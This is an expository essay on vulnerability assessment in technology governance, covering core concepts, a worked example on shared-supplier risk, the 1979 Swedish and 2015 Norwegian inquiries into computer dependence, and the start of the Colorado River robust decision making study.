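# Vulnerability Assessment in the Long-Term Governance of Technology

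## What a vulnerability assessment is and how one is done

A vulnerability assessment is a study of where and why a society, system or plan would break under stress, carried out before anyone knows which shock will come. Engineers assess power grids and water supplies this way, city planners assess neighbourhoods that may flood or overheat, and some governments have assessed whole countries. In computing, the phrase usually refers more narrowly to a search of software or a network for known flaws. The broader kind takes most of its vocabulary from research on natural disasters and, later, climate change, but its ideas also apply readily to technology. A country that runs its hospitals, payments and telephones on a handful of computer systems has weak points in much the same sense as a town on a flood plain.

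### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity

A *hazard* is an event, process or actor that could cause harm. It is usually called a *threat* when someone intends the harm. *Exposure* means the people, services or assets that the hazard can reach. *Vulnerability* is any property of the society or system itself that makes it prone to harm if the hazard occurs. The official United Nations definition, in *Vulnerability* (2017) by the UN office for disaster risk reduction (UNDRR), covers physical, social, economic and environmental conditions, so it includes both a weak wall and the poverty of the family behind it.

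*Capacity* reduces vulnerability, and it comes in two kinds. Coping capacity is the means to absorb a shock, respond to it and recover soon afterwards. Adaptive capacity is the means to change rules, habits and structures over years so that future shocks do less harm. A society with enough of both has *resilience*, the ability to keep or regain its essential functions after a shock.

Nathaniel Cooke's introduction to disaster research, written for people who come to risk from forecasting, gives the example of an earthquake and a village. The earthquake is the hazard, and the village's exposure is its location in an earthquake zone. Its vulnerabilities are badly built houses and the lack of a warning system. Its capacities are villagers who have lived through disasters before, own useful tools, and eventually organise the relief. The earthquake may also trigger a landslide or destroy the village's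 only granary, causing hunger and then conflict. The granary is a *single point of failure*, a component whose loss stops everything that depends on it. The progression from collapsed building to famine to conflict is a *cascade*, a failure that spreads from one system to others through their dependencies.

Risk, the potential for harm, results from all of these together. Textbooks sometimes write it as hazard times exposure times vulnerability, divided by capacity. Cooke warns against putting numbers into this formula. It correctly shows that there is no risk if any of the first three is zero, as when an earthquake strikes an empty desert. Beyond that, the calculation can't be done because there are no units for dividing the weakness of a village's walls by the help its neighbours can give.

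Eastern Afghanistan has many villages like Cooke's. On 31 August 2025, a magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck Kunar Province around midnight and killed more than 2,200 people. *Afghanistan's August 2025 Earthquake Reveals the Cost of International Isolation* (United Nations University, 2025) reports 13,241 damaged or destroyed buildings within 50 kilometres, mainly rural mudbrick houses. Most residents were asleep inside. Weeks of monsoon rain had loosened the slopes, so landslides blocked the roads rescuers needed. Cuts in foreign aid had already left the response short of money, and rules against women seeing male doctors without a chaperone kept some injured women from treatment.

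Comparisons with other earthquakes suggest that the hazard alone does not explain that toll. *Why was the Afghanistan earthquake so deadly?* (Ahmed, 2025) compares the Afghan earthquake with the one in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2011, which was of similar magnitude, shallower and right by a city, but killed 185 people. The contrast between Chile and Haiti in 2010 is starker. Chile's earthquake released about 500 times the energy of Haiti's, according to Lovett's *Why Chile fared better than Haiti*, yet an early count put Chile's dead at 708, against an estimated 230,000 in Haiti. UNDRR's *Building codes saves lives* credits the strict codes Chile adopted after a huge earthquake in 1960. These comparisons are not controlled experiments. Haiti's earthquake was closer to the surface, and the time of day greatly affects how many people die when roofs fall in. But differences in the hazard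 are very unlikely to explain why the much weaker earthquake killed so many more people.

An assessment can trace the causes of vulnerability back a long way. The Pressure and Release model, a standard scheme in disaster research that Cooke also describes, attributes unsafe conditions, such as mud walls, to immediate social pressures, and those pressures to root causes in politics and economics. United Nations University blames root causes, namely decades of conflict and Afghanistan's growing isolation since 2021. Ahmed focuses on unsafe conditions and proposes continuous bands in the walls and reinforcement at the corners and along doors and windows, which cost little and would save lives. A village council can act on Ahmed's diagnosis but not on the other, though both can be right.

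Two vulnerability assessments may measure different things, because the definition of vulnerability has changed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, counted exposure as part of vulnerability in its 2001 and 2007 reports but separated the two in 2014, according to *Urban futures and climate change* (Jurgilevich, 2021).

### The steps of an assessment

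Practice varies, but the work tends to go through the same seven steps.

Assessors first set the boundary of the assessment by deciding which place or system to study, over what period, and which harms count. These choices often determine the result. If the village's grain comes over a mountain pass, a boundary drawn around the houses leaves out the pass, which may be the weakest part of the village's food supply.

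Next, the assessors list the functions to protect. Feeding the village is a function, and the granary is an object that provides one way to do it. For a country, the list concentrates on *critical systems*, those whose serious disruption would threaten many lives or the basic working of society.

Then they map dependencies by asking what each function needs, what those things need in turn, and how long each can keep working without what it needs. A clinic needs electricity, its generator needs diesel, and the diesel comes by road. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose Normal Accident Theory Cooke summarises, gave two properties to look for. Interactive complexity means that a single part can affect many others in ways the operators don't expect. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly forces a change in another, with no slack between them. Perrow thought that systems with a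 lot of both would have major accidents sooner or later, however careful the staff.

Once they have mapped the system, the assessors look for weak points by removing one component, on paper or in a computer model, and seeing which functions stop. Then they remove pairs, and then everything within one area, as a flood or fire might. A network of 100 components has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples, so they eventually have to sample combinations or ask people who know the system which ones to test. No complete model exists for a whole society, so assessors rely on interviews and old incident reports instead.

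The fifth step is to rank the vulnerabilities. Sensible criteria include how many functions a failure would stop, how quickly it would stop them, how long repair would take, and whether a substitute exists. Some assessors combine many measurable stand-ins, or indicators, into one composite index. Every method involves value judgements that no technique can settle, such as whether a week without payments is worse than a day without ambulances.

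The sixth step is to propose remedies. Following Perrow, one can simplify the system, add buffers and delay between its parts, or make its state easier for operators to read. But remedies tend to cause problems of their own. Every safety feature is one more component that can interact with the rest, and workers who feel safe may take less care. Perrow also argued that complex systems need decentralised control, so that people on the spot can act, while tightly coupled systems need central control, so that someone can react fast. These needs conflict in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow recommended abandoning such systems. Other scholars find that too fatalistic.

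Assessors have to repeat the assessment once the remedies are in place, because the remedies and other changes since the first assessment have altered the system's vulnerabilities. A clinic that buys a second generator, for example, gains very little if both generators draw on the same fuel tank.

### Three services and one supplier

A simple calculation shows why mapping dependencies matters. Suppose a town relies on card payments, hospital records and the telephone network, and each has a 2% probability of failing in a given year. In one case the services have separate suppliers and fail independently, and in the other they share one supplier and all fail when it does.

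| | Independent services | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a given service fails in a year | 2% | 2% |
| Expected number of outages per year | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Probability of at least one outage | 5.9% | 2% |
| Probability that all three fail | 0.0008% | 2% |

The expected number of outages is 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 a year in both towns, but the probability of losing all three services in a year is 2,500 times higher in the second. It is 0.02 there, or once in 50 years, compared with 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 in the first, or once in 125,000 years. Comparing only the averages would miss this difference. The real gap is wider than the table shows, because three independent failures in one year might happen months apart, while the shared failure takes away all three services at once, just when people would want to use one in place of another.

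Experience won't necessarily show which arrangement is more dangerous either. The shared supplier is the more dangerous one, but a town that relies on it has about an 82% chance of going ten years without an outage, compared with about 55% for the town with independent services.

Partial dependence also increases the risk. If the shared supplier causes only a tenth of each service's failures, the probability of losing all three is about 0.2%, roughly 250 times what it would be if the services failed independently.

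### Asking what would break, whatever the cause

The 2% in the example is made up. An engineer could estimate the figure from records for an old technology, but for a new one there may be nothing to estimate it from. If the true figure were 10%, the shared supplier would make total failure 100 times as likely; if it were 0.1%, a million times as likely. Someone who knows only who depends on whom can therefore tell which town is more fragile, but not by how much.

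Someone making a vulnerability assessment tries to identify what the society could not withstand, whatever the cause, rather than forecast what will happen and how likely it is.

In *Vulnerability and Risk*, Sarewitz, Pielke and Keykhah (2003) make the classic case for vulnerability assessment. They argue that understanding and reducing vulnerability does not require accurate predictions of extreme events. One of their examples is a giant garbage dump near Manila. In July 2000, its side collapsed after being soaked by monsoon rain, killing more than 200 people. The collapse had no precedent, so nobody could have calculated its probability beforehand. But anyone could have seen that the thousands of people living and working on the dump were in danger from many hazards, including epidemics.

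They are also sceptical about the available predictions. Seismologists gave a 95% probability to an earthquake on the Parkfield stretch of California's San Andreas fault between 1985 and 1993, but it didn't come until 2004. Forecasts can also do harm. In 1997 and 1998 scientists warned farmers in southern Africa that the El Niño climate pattern would probably bring drought. The rains were plentiful, but much of the region still ended the season short of grain, at least partly because farmers who heeded the warning had changed their planting.

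Even a good forecast may not reduce vulnerability. Sarewitz and colleagues point out that better estimates of terrorism risk would have let the World Trade Center's insurer charge higher premiums and cover its losses in 2001, but would not have made airliners harder to hijack. Reducing vulnerability always reduces expected losses, they say, but losses can also be reduced or spread without reducing vulnerability.

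There is some technical evidence that the two questions lead to different answers. Johansson, Hassel and Zio (2013), in *Reliability and vulnerability analyses of critical infrastructures*, tried both on a standard test model of a power grid. For the probability-based analysis, they used a Monte Carlo method, in which a computer repeatedly draws random failures in proportion to their likelihood. For the vulnerability analysis, they examined how well the grid withstood strains and what happened when parts of it failed. The random draws gave a good picture of how the grid would normally behave but missed a large portion of the high-consequence scenarios, which the vulnerability analysis identified. The study tested only one fairly simple grid, and the missed scenarios may well be improbable. Johansson and colleagues want engineers to use both kinds of analysis, which seems right.

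Vulnerability assessment is appealing for technologies whose effects nobody can yet predict. These technologies have no track record from which to calculate frequencies, and people keep changing how they use them. Experts often face *deep uncertainty*, meaning that they cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the model for calculating them. But an assessor can check now whether a hospital depends on a single software supplier. A remedy such as a tested backup procedure on paper will help whether the software fails because of an attack, a faulty update or the supplier's bankruptcy.

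But the method has limits that its advocates sometimes don't admit. "Whatever the cause" is an exaggeration. A mudbrick wall is weak against sideways shaking but irrelevant to a drought, so assessors always have some family of stresses in mind. They also can't ignore likelihood. Sarewitz and colleagues concede that people on a flood plain would be foolish to spend enormous sums on protection against asteroids, and they allow for a rough sense of what is reasonable, drawn from history, general science and personal experience. That works for floods, but a brand-new technology has no history and nobody has experience with it, so when assessors rank their findings, they end up in the argument about probabilities they had hoped to avoid.

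Money can also keep people from acting on a correct assessment. The costs of reducing vulnerability are easy to calculate and must be paid now, while the benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen or does less harm, and one can only guess how large that benefit is. After the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989, insurers asked the US Congress to protect them from catastrophic losses, but their lobbyists firmly opposed tying that protection to any duty to make buildings safer.

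### Assessing future vulnerability

The assessment described so far covers a society as it is today. That isn't enough for long-term governance, because the shock may come in twenty years, when the society will be different. A hospital that can fall back on paper now may by then have no staff who remember how. That would reduce its coping capacity even if the hazard stayed the same.

Changes in society may even matter more than changes in the hazard. Sarewitz and colleagues cite calculations for tropical cyclones in which growth in population and wealth adds 20 to 60 times as much to losses over fifty years as a more dangerous climate does. The calculations use IPCC inputs from the 1990s and around 2000 and cover only one kind of storm, so the exact multiple is not very reliable. But even a much smaller multiple would be a reason to examine changes in society as well as in the hazard.

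Climate assessments have often left out future social and economic change. *A systematic review of dynamics in climate risk and vulnerability assessments* (Jurgilevich et al., 2017) examined 42 local and regional assessments, of which 26 considered future conditions. Half of the 26 combined future climate data with current social and economic data, and only nine let both exposure and vulnerability change over time. Lack of data was part of the reason, as some of the assessors noted. Researchers build scenarios of future population and wealth, but these are often not detailed enough to compare one neighbourhood with the next. The sample stops in 2015, and practice has changed somewhat since then. A newer review, *Challenges and opportunities in climate risk assessment*, finds that researchers increasingly treat exposure and vulnerability as changing with society.

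In the thesis, Jurgilevich distinguishes two approaches to assessing future vulnerability. One treats it as a snapshot, extending today's indicators to a year such as 2050 and mapping the result. The other treats it as a process, and tries to work out what drives people into vulnerability and how those drivers affect each other. The snapshot approach shows where vulnerability might be high but is poor at tracing root causes.

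Jurgilevich, Räsänen and Juhola (2021), in *Assessing the dynamics of urban vulnerability to climate change*, applied the second approach to Helsinki, looking ahead to 2050. They listed 33 drivers of social and land-use change, based on earlier studies and the advice of nine experts. Ten city officials ranked the drivers, which cut the list to 12. The researchers then wrote these 12 into three scenarios the city already had for its master plan. For each scenario, they asked eleven officials to mark on a map where particular changes would happen, such as green space shrinking or housing prices rising. Mapping nine indicators under three scenarios produced 27 maps. The researchers did not mention vulnerability in the questionnaire, to avoid steering the answers.

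The study's design is clever, but its evidence is thin. Eleven people from one city administration drew the maps, and the study left out age, health and education, which have a lot to do with who dies in a heatwave. The maps record informed opinion about three possible futures for Helsinki, and nobody will be able to check them for decades.

How useful such maps are depends on who receives them, which is the subject of Jurgilevich's single-author article in *Futures*, *Governance modes and epistemologies of future-oriented vulnerability assessments* (2021). According to the University of Helsinki's summary, *Vulnerability assessment scholarship should engage with mixed methods research*, the article advises assessors to find out first how the authority makes its plans, and to combine quantitative and qualitative methods so that they can explain why people are vulnerable. The thesis distinguishes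 two ways of planning. Under "predict-and-plan", officials take a single forecast and prepare for it, so they would probably pick one of the three Helsinkis and build for it. Under "anticipatory governance", they keep several futures in view, watch for signs of which one is arriving, and adjust. Scenarios, horizon scanning and exercises belong to this second approach.

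## Sweden and Norway: two national inquiries into dependence on computers

In the late 1970s, Sårbarhetskommittén (SÅRK), a vulnerability committee working for Sweden's defence ministry, assessed how vulnerable the country had become to the failure of its computers. Its report, *ADB och samhällets sårbarhet* ("Data processing and the vulnerability of society"), appeared in 1979. Norway held a comparable inquiry in 2014 and 2015, when it was already one of the most digitalised countries in the world.

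### How the Swedish committee worked

Sweden's defence minister, Eric Krönmark, appointed the committee's seven members on 26 May 1977. In his instructions, he wrote that nearly every sector needed working computers and that going back to paper was becoming steadily harder. He estimated that about 80% of all data processing took place in the big-city regions. A single service bureau, a firm that processed other organisations' data on its own machines, could serve tens of thousands of companies. He wanted the committee to consider terrorism and peacetime pressure from abroad as well as war, and to work out how planners of new systems should take vulnerability into account.

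SÅRK defined vulnerability partly by how sensitive the structure of society made it to disruption, and partly by how easily an adversary could attack it. The committee considered a sector highly vulnerable if an attacker could disrupt it at a reasonable cost and the disruption would have serious consequences for society. It also studied fires and landslides, although the definition, taken literally, excludes them.

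In spring 1978 the committee interviewed large computer users about their weak points and suppliers about Sweden's dependence on foreign equipment. The 25 organisations that took part included Volvo, Ericsson, the national police, the tax board and IBM's Swedish subsidiary. In June the committee delivered an interim report, which the defence ministry sent to dozens of agencies, unions and trade associations for comment. An overwhelming majority of those who replied accepted the report's general conclusions.

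Relying on interviews is a weakness because people were judging their own work. Embarrassing answers, such as an organisation's admission that it had no disaster plan, are convincing, but a computer department's report that its software was basically fine is less so.

The committee also had to decide how much to publish, since a list of weak points is useful to an attacker. It left out most such details but printed some sensitive facts that it thought a foreign power would already know and Swedish decision-makers might not.

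### Threats from outside

SÅRK divided its factors into external and internal ones. The external factors were crime, misuse for political ends, acts of war, and disasters and accidents.

Most of the evidence on serious crime came from abroad. A militant group in Italy had attacked data centres at least ten times since May 1976, when it threw Molotov cocktails into a local tax office and destroyed eight terminals. Two people had stolen 540 magnetic tapes and 48 disk packs from the British chemical company ICI and demanded £275,000 for their return. They took both the originals and the backup copies, and ICI estimated that rebuilding the system would have taken six person-years. The crime resembled a modern ransomware attack, except that the thieves physically removed the data. Sweden had seen less serious crime. A 1977 police survey found 30 cases, mostly property crimes, though one saboteur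 had cut the power to a data centre.

The committee's concerns about political misuse included the possibility that a foreign state might withhold spare parts or block the lines to computers abroad. One scenario required no technical skill. Payment systems relied on people using preprinted, machine-readable slips, so a large group of angry citizens could cause chaos at many agencies and companies by sending in handwritten slips instead, each for part of the sum they owed.

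In a war, an enemy could put much of Sweden's computing out of action by occupying or bombing a fairly small area. The electromagnetic pulse from a few high-altitude nuclear explosions could also disable computers across Europe, including Sweden's, even if Sweden stayed neutral.

In January 1973, an accidental explosion in power cables near the town of Härnösand left most households there without electricity for about three days. When engineers reconnected everyone, the load blacked out the town again.

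### Eleven weaknesses inside the systems

The internal factors were weaknesses that came with the way organisations used computers. There were eleven.

| Internal factor | What SÅRK found |
|---|---|
| Registers with sensitive contents | Population data combined with map coordinates could help an occupier locate particular groups of people |
| Systems with sensitive functions | Social insurance, bank payments and the distribution of goods all relied on computers |
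| Concentration | Three counties had 62% of the country's computers and nearly 75% of its terminals in late 1975 |
| Interdependence | The social insurance board received 45.6 million transactions a year from other organisations on magnetic tape |
| Large collections of data | Foreign intelligence services could combine harmless facts to work out secret ones |
| Users' lack of knowledge | Most organisations saw no great danger, but studies ranked mistakes and omissions as the biggest threat to computer security |
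| Quality of hardware and software | Faults caused expense and delay but did not seem to be a serious vulnerability |
| Key staff | Most organisations expected severe trouble or a complete stop if they lost twelve people |
| Documentation | Organisations often failed to record changes to their systems |
| Disaster planning | Only a few organisations had a plan |
| Foreign dependence | Swedish production amounted to about 10% of the supply of integrated circuits |

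SÅRK thought the large central systems were the main problem. One data company served 125 savings banks, and another ran the computing of most Swedish municipalities. An earlier government committee had pointed out that a few big centres can be easier and cheaper to protect than many small ones. SÅRK partly agreed, but replied that even costly protection would probably fail against a well-planned terrorist attack, and that insiders are hard to guard against. A small centre also needs less protection, because attacking it achieves less.

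Some who commented on the interim report objected, more convincingly, that small centres that constantly exchange data depend on the lines between them, so spreading out the machines may only move the weak point. The committee conceded this could happen where an organisation really needed up-to-date information from the whole country. But it thought many system designers demanded fast links they had little need for.

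Most of the organisations could cope with losing two of their computer specialists, but losing six would bring some to a halt. Mobilisation for war could take many more than six. According to a study by the labour market board and the employers' federation, 80% of computing staff were conscripts with command or specialist roles, and the armed forces did not want to release them. An agency's plan to keep its computers running in wartime could therefore rely on people the army also planned to use, and no one would notice the conflict without comparing the two plans.

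Disaster planning was poor even among technically advanced organisations. A consultancy interviewed eight of them in 1977 and found that none had written a plan. Most of the organisations that the committee itself interviewed had no manual routines to fall back on, and many said such routines would be almost impossible to run. Yet even a simple plan could help, as IBM's did when the company recovered fairly quickly from a fire that destroyed much of its program library in New York in 1972. IBM said that making everyone think the problem through beforehand had mattered more than the document itself.

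The best example of foreign dependence is Malmö's fire brigade, whose register of hazards at about 250 local companies was processed by a computer in Cleveland, Ohio. When an automatic fire alarm went off in Malmö, that computer sent back a printout with details of the building, the water supply and any dangerous chemicals. The committee also asked organisations how long they could keep their computers running if a blockade cut off all supplies. Those that felt able to answer gave figures from two or three months to two years. The more optimistic ones planned to repair more parts and take others from less important machines.

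### Looking ahead from 1979

Krönmark had asked for a look at the future but did not specify how far ahead. SÅRK considered forecasts in this field extremely risky and thought it almost impossible to propose measures certain to suit conditions a few years later. It expected any rules to need revising soon, as had happened with Sweden's data protection act of 1973.

It did predict that computers would become smaller, faster and cheaper, which would make it easier to spread them around the country. More of them would exchange data directly, international networks would grow, and so would dependence on foreign parts. Crime would increase as payments moved onto computers. People might read newspapers on a screen.

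Most of these predictions came true, but they extended trends that were already visible. The committee did not work out alternative futures, which the researchers in Helsinki later did. Cheap computers spread computing across offices and homes in the 1980s and 1990s, a development the committee had welcomed as a way out of concentration. It did not foresee that fast networks would then let organisations move much of that computing back into a few very large data centres.

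### The permit law and what replaced it

The committee concluded that the vulnerability of the computerised society was "unacceptably high" and would rise further unless someone acted. It also admitted that a long list of risks tends to make readers too pessimistic, and that many of the dangers were unlikely to materialise. Each agency or company had decided for itself to computerise, and nobody had assessed the combined effect of these decisions, but the committee did not accuse anyone of recklessness.

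Its remedy was a draft vulnerability act. Every public body outside the armed forces would need a permit to use computers, unless the use obviously carried no risk. The Data Inspection Board, which already enforced the data protection act, would handle the applications. Systems that the government or parliament had decided to create would need no permit, but the Board would have to give its opinion first. In reviewing applications, it would consider issues including location, staffing, documentation, backup routines, disaster plans, links to other systems and processing abroad. It would hardly ever refuse a permit, but it could attach binding conditions. Systems already in use would have five years' grace unless their owners changed them substantially.

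The board would judge each case separately, because a measure that reduces vulnerability in one respect can increase it in another. This approach makes sense, but it would have meant a great deal of work for an agency that had to cover most of the public sector.

Private companies would face lighter rules, needing permits only for population registers and for registers of people who might interest foreign intelligence services. Banks, insurers, transport companies and other important firms would only have to notify the board of what they were running and where. SÅRK reasoned that a failure at a private company often hurts the company before it hurts society, and that commercial pressure sometimes makes firms more careful. The first argument is hard to reconcile with the committee's own warning that an interruption of bank payments would quickly cause trouble for society as a whole.

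Two of the seven members, Olof Hertz and Per-Gunnar Vinge, formally dissented from the report. Jan Freese, who ran the Data Inspection Board and would have gained the new powers, added a separate statement.

The government did not introduce the permit system. In 1981 it set up an advisory body, the Vulnerability Board, which promoted a method called Security by Analysis. The method helps an organisation assess its own systems by relying on the people who work with them every day to find the weak points. Butler Cox's *Threats to Computer Systems* (1986), a consultancy's report for its corporate members, noted "extensive experience" of the method in Sweden and surprisingly little experience of risk analysis among members elsewhere. The report is evidence that Swedish organisations used the method, but it does not show that the method made them safer.

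Butler Cox also gave reasons to prefer simple advice to elaborate analysis. Managers rarely had reliable statistics on threats, and attackers changed their behaviour to get around each new defence. Very simple management practices would have prevented most of the reported break-ins and computer frauds. Even so, few organisations had comprehensive disaster plans, seven years after the Swedish committee had made the same complaint.

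A more basic limitation of the voluntary approach was that an organisation can't examine itself and discover concentration or interdependence, the problems that had worried the committee most. A bank may analyse its own computer centre well without learning that its competitors rely on the same supplier. Financial supervisors now face this problem again with AI.

### The American replies

The Swedish government had the report translated into English, and American computer scientists soon began discussing its argument. In *Security, Privacy, and National Vulnerability*, Willis Ware (1981) of the RAND Corporation wrote that the argument that "a computer is different", and so poses a special kind of danger, was in many instances a myth that obscured the major issues. Ware suggested that there were technological or other answers to several of the Swedish worries, including data lines that run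 through many countries, sensitive national databases, physical attacks on computer centres and manipulation by a foreign state.

The Swedish interviews suggest that the availability of answers was not the main obstacle, though Ware may well have been right that they existed. Disaster plans were an old and inexpensive idea, yet most of the organisations still didn't have one.

The question also came up at the National Computer Conference, a large American meeting, where Lance Hoffman presented a paper in 1982 on how the vulnerabilities of information systems affect society. *Resiliency of the computerized society*, presented there in 1983, asked whether computers had created a new vulnerability or whether society could absorb large disruptions without lasting harm. It acknowledged that failures could spread through networks and seriously impair a whole area of national life, but concluded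 that modern societies, "at least the United States", still appeared resilient.

According to figures that SÅRK cited, American companies had 90% of the world computer market by value in 1974. The United States therefore had little reason to fear a blockade of spare parts, whereas Sweden did have reason to fear one. The two countries could differ in how vulnerable they were even if they used the same machines in the same way.

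### Which Swedish findings held up

Later events confirmed several of the committee's main concerns. In November 2011, a technical fault at one IT supplier, Tieto, disrupted about fifty Swedish organisations at once, including pharmacies, the vehicle inspection service and several municipalities. SÅRK had also warned that even minor computer faults could leave shops without goods. It had consulted KF, the cooperative federation behind the Coop supermarkets, among others. In July 2021, Coop had to close most of its roughly 800 shops because criminals had attacked software that one of its suppliers used to manage the tills.

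A scandal at the Swedish Transport Agency most closely matches the committee's concerns. The committee had listed the driving-licence register among the sensitive registers, and had written that Sweden could not run security checks on service staff from other countries. In 2015 the agency handed its computer operations to IBM, and technicians abroad gained access to its registers without Swedish security clearance. Two ministers lost their posts over the affair in 2017.

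These examples are weak evidence of the committee's foresight, because anyone who lists fifteen kinds of weakness and waits forty years will find events to match. A fairer test is whether the committee ranked the weaknesses correctly. It was right to put large shared systems at the top, but badly wrong to treat software quality as a minor matter. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

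The committee examined software quality and concentration in separate chapters and didn't consider their combined effect. A fault becomes a danger to society when thousands of organisations run the same program. The mistake is understandable, because in 1978 large organisations often wrote their own programs, so a fault usually affected only one of them.

Some of the committee's fears have not come true. Sweden has not had a campaign of terrorist attacks on data centres, as Italy did, and no foreign power has cut off its supply of computer parts. The committee may still have been right, since a weakness can exist for decades before anything tests it.

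SÅRK's view of processing data abroad has aged less well. It treated this mainly as a risk, although it mentioned that SWIFT, the international payment network, ran on two identical sites in different countries. In February 2022, days before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine changed its law so that public bodies could store data on servers abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles. Dependence on foreign computers can weaken a country in a trade dispute but protect it in a war, so an assessor has to say which situation they are considering.

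### Norway follows the chains

Norway examined its dependence on computers as part of a wider inquiry. In 1999 its government appointed a commission under a former prime minister, Kåre Willoch, to study the vulnerability of society as a whole. The commission's 2000 report, *Et sårbart samfunn* ("A vulnerable society"), proposed a single ministry for safety and security at home. The government instead left each ministry in charge of its own sector, and in 2003 it set up a civil protection directorate and a national security authority to help coordinate them.

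That division of responsibility was one of the main problems for the next inquiry, the Committee of Digital Vulnerabilities in Society (2015), usually called the Lysne committee after its chair, the computer scientist Olav Lysne. The government appointed it in 2014, and it reported on 30 November 2015. Its central idea was the digital value chain, the whole series of suppliers and systems that a service depends on.

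The Lysne committee found chains of dependence behind every critical function it studied, and concluded that no sector could control its digital vulnerability alone. A mobile phone payment, for example, needs a bank, a telephone network and electricity, and different laws and supervisors govern each of them. If a subcontractor has moved key operations to another country, the service is also exposed to weaknesses in that country's electricity supply and networks. Problems can also appear far from their cause. A fault in the telephone network can force the authorities to close road tunnels and can keep doctors from opening patients' files.

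Nearly all the chains the committee followed passed through the core network of Telenor, Norway's largest telephone company. A core network carries traffic between regions and connects the local networks. The committee had no complaint about how Telenor ran the network, which was well developed and historically very stable. But human error, sabotage or a disloyal employee could still paralyse it, and most areas of society would then suffer at the same time. The committee judged the total social value that depended on this one network to be "unacceptably high", the phrase the Swedes had used in 1979.

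The committee based this judgement on how much would stop if the network failed, which it could establish, rather than on the probability of a failure. A good record proves little here, since the town with one shared supplier in the earlier example would also probably go ten years without an outage. How much disruption is acceptable is a value judgement, and the committee made it openly.

The Norwegian inquiry recommended that at least one other company should have a nationwide core network as good as Telenor's in coverage, choice of routes, spare capacity and independence. Independence is probably the hardest to achieve. A competitor that rents Telenor's cables gives customers more choice but not much more protection, since digging through a shared cable can disrupt both companies' services.

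The other recommendations dealt mostly with institutions. The Lysne committee wanted the justice ministry to have more power to impose measures across sectors, and a common framework for handling serious attacks, because victims had found the agencies poorly coordinated. It also called for a national centre against cybercrime, more expertise among supervisors, a national strategy for teaching cyber security, and clearer responsibility for regulating space activities, since many services depend on satellites.

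The committee resisted two demands made in the name of security. It opposed restrictions on encryption, arguing that they would hurt law-abiding users without stopping criminals from using it. It also thought surveillance of data traffic crossing Norway's borders was too intrusive to introduce without a full official study and a public debate.

Norway has carried out much of what the first Lysne committee recommended for its institutions. A second committee under Lysne studied border surveillance in 2016, and parliament passed a law allowing a form of it in 2020. The cybercrime centre opened within the national criminal investigation service in 2019, and the government published a strategy for cyber security skills that year. Progress on the core network has been slower. From 2018 the state paid for a trial of an alternative, but this falls far short of a second network equal to Telenor's.

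### Assessing early or late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying dilemma in 1980, the year after the Swedish report. While a technology is young, society can change it fairly easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

SÅRK illustrated the cost of waiting with a 1973 estimate by the Swedish defence staff of what it would take to protect a computer installation against conventional bombs. For a site that cost 1.8 million kronor to build and equip, protection would add about 53% (just under 1 million) if planned from the start, and about 133% (2.4 million) if added afterwards.

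Sweden was already rather late by this standard. The committee described a thoroughly computerised society and expected restructuring it to take a very long time, even though the technology now allowed better designs. It could still hope to influence the next generation of systems, but it could not tell which of them would become critical, so its permit law had to be very broad.

The Norwegians had the opposite problem. They could trace actual chains of dependence and identify the most important component, and they knew from experience that a programming error in one component could bring down a major mobile network. But the remedy was difficult, because it meant building a second network across a long and mountainous country.

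A country that adopts a technology early has to find out for itself what can go wrong, and waiting doesn't necessarily give it more examples to learn from. SÅRK knew of no comparable public inquiry abroad. Thirty-six years later, the Lysne committee similarly complained that Norway had gone so far with digitalisation that there were usually no clear examples from other countries to use as a reference.

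Whatever one thinks of permits, the Swedish draft law responded sensibly to the dilemma. It would have required a review whenever an organisation built a new system or substantially changed an old one, which is when changes are cheapest. However, reviewing systems one at a time would not have revealed a chain of dependencies like those that led to Telenor. Finding such chains requires mapping the dependencies between organisations and updating the map every few years as suppliers change.

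## The Colorado River: finding the conditions in which a long-term plan fails

About forty million people in the American West get water from the Colorado River. In January 2010, the seven US states that share the river and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs its largest dams, began to study whether the river could meet their needs until 2060. The Swedish and Norwegian committees had relied on interviews and case studies, but the Colorado's managers already had a computer model of the river. They could run their plan through thousands of simulated futures, see where it failed, and look for what the failures had in common.

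This method is called *robust decision making*. RAND, an American research organisation, developed it for choices under deep uncertainty. A robust strategy performs acceptably in a wide range of futures, even if another strategy would do better in the most likely one. Water planners traditionally take a single projection of demand, assume that the river will vary as it did in the past, and look for the cheapest way to reach a target level of reliability. Climate research had given the Colorado's planners good reason to doubt that the river would keep to its past pattern, but projections of its future flow ranged from slightly higher than in the past to much lower.

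The bureau published the Colorado River Basin Study in December 2012, after nearly three years' work. RAND researchers joined bureau staff and engineering consultants to analyse the gap between supply and demand, according to RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges of the Coming 50* (2012). David Groves and colleagues described the methods in RAND's *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (2013).

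### The plan and its two failure lines

The plan under test was the current way of running the river. It goes back to the Colorado River Compact of 1922, which divided the basin in two at Lee Ferry in northern Arizona. The compact gave 7.5 million acre-feet (maf) a year to the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same amount to the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). An acre-foot is the water that would cover an acre to a depth of one foot, and 1 maf is about 1.2 cubic kilometres. A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 maf a year, bringing the total to 16.5 maf.

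The team measured hydropower, ecosystem health and recreation, among other things, but focused on two criteria when searching for vulnerabilities. The Upper Basin fails if the flow it passes down to the Lower Basin, averaged over ten years, drops below 7.5 million acre-feet a year. The Lower Basin fails if the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, drops below 1,000 feet above sea level.

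People have to choose which lake level counts as failure, and their choice can become outdated. In 2012, the deeper of Las Vegas's two intake pipes sat at 1,000 feet, so the city could have lost its main source of water if Lake Mead had fallen to that level. Las Vegas finished a much deeper intake in 2015. A fall to 1,000 feet would now harm the city less, but it would still be a disaster for farmers downstream.

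### Building 23,508 futures

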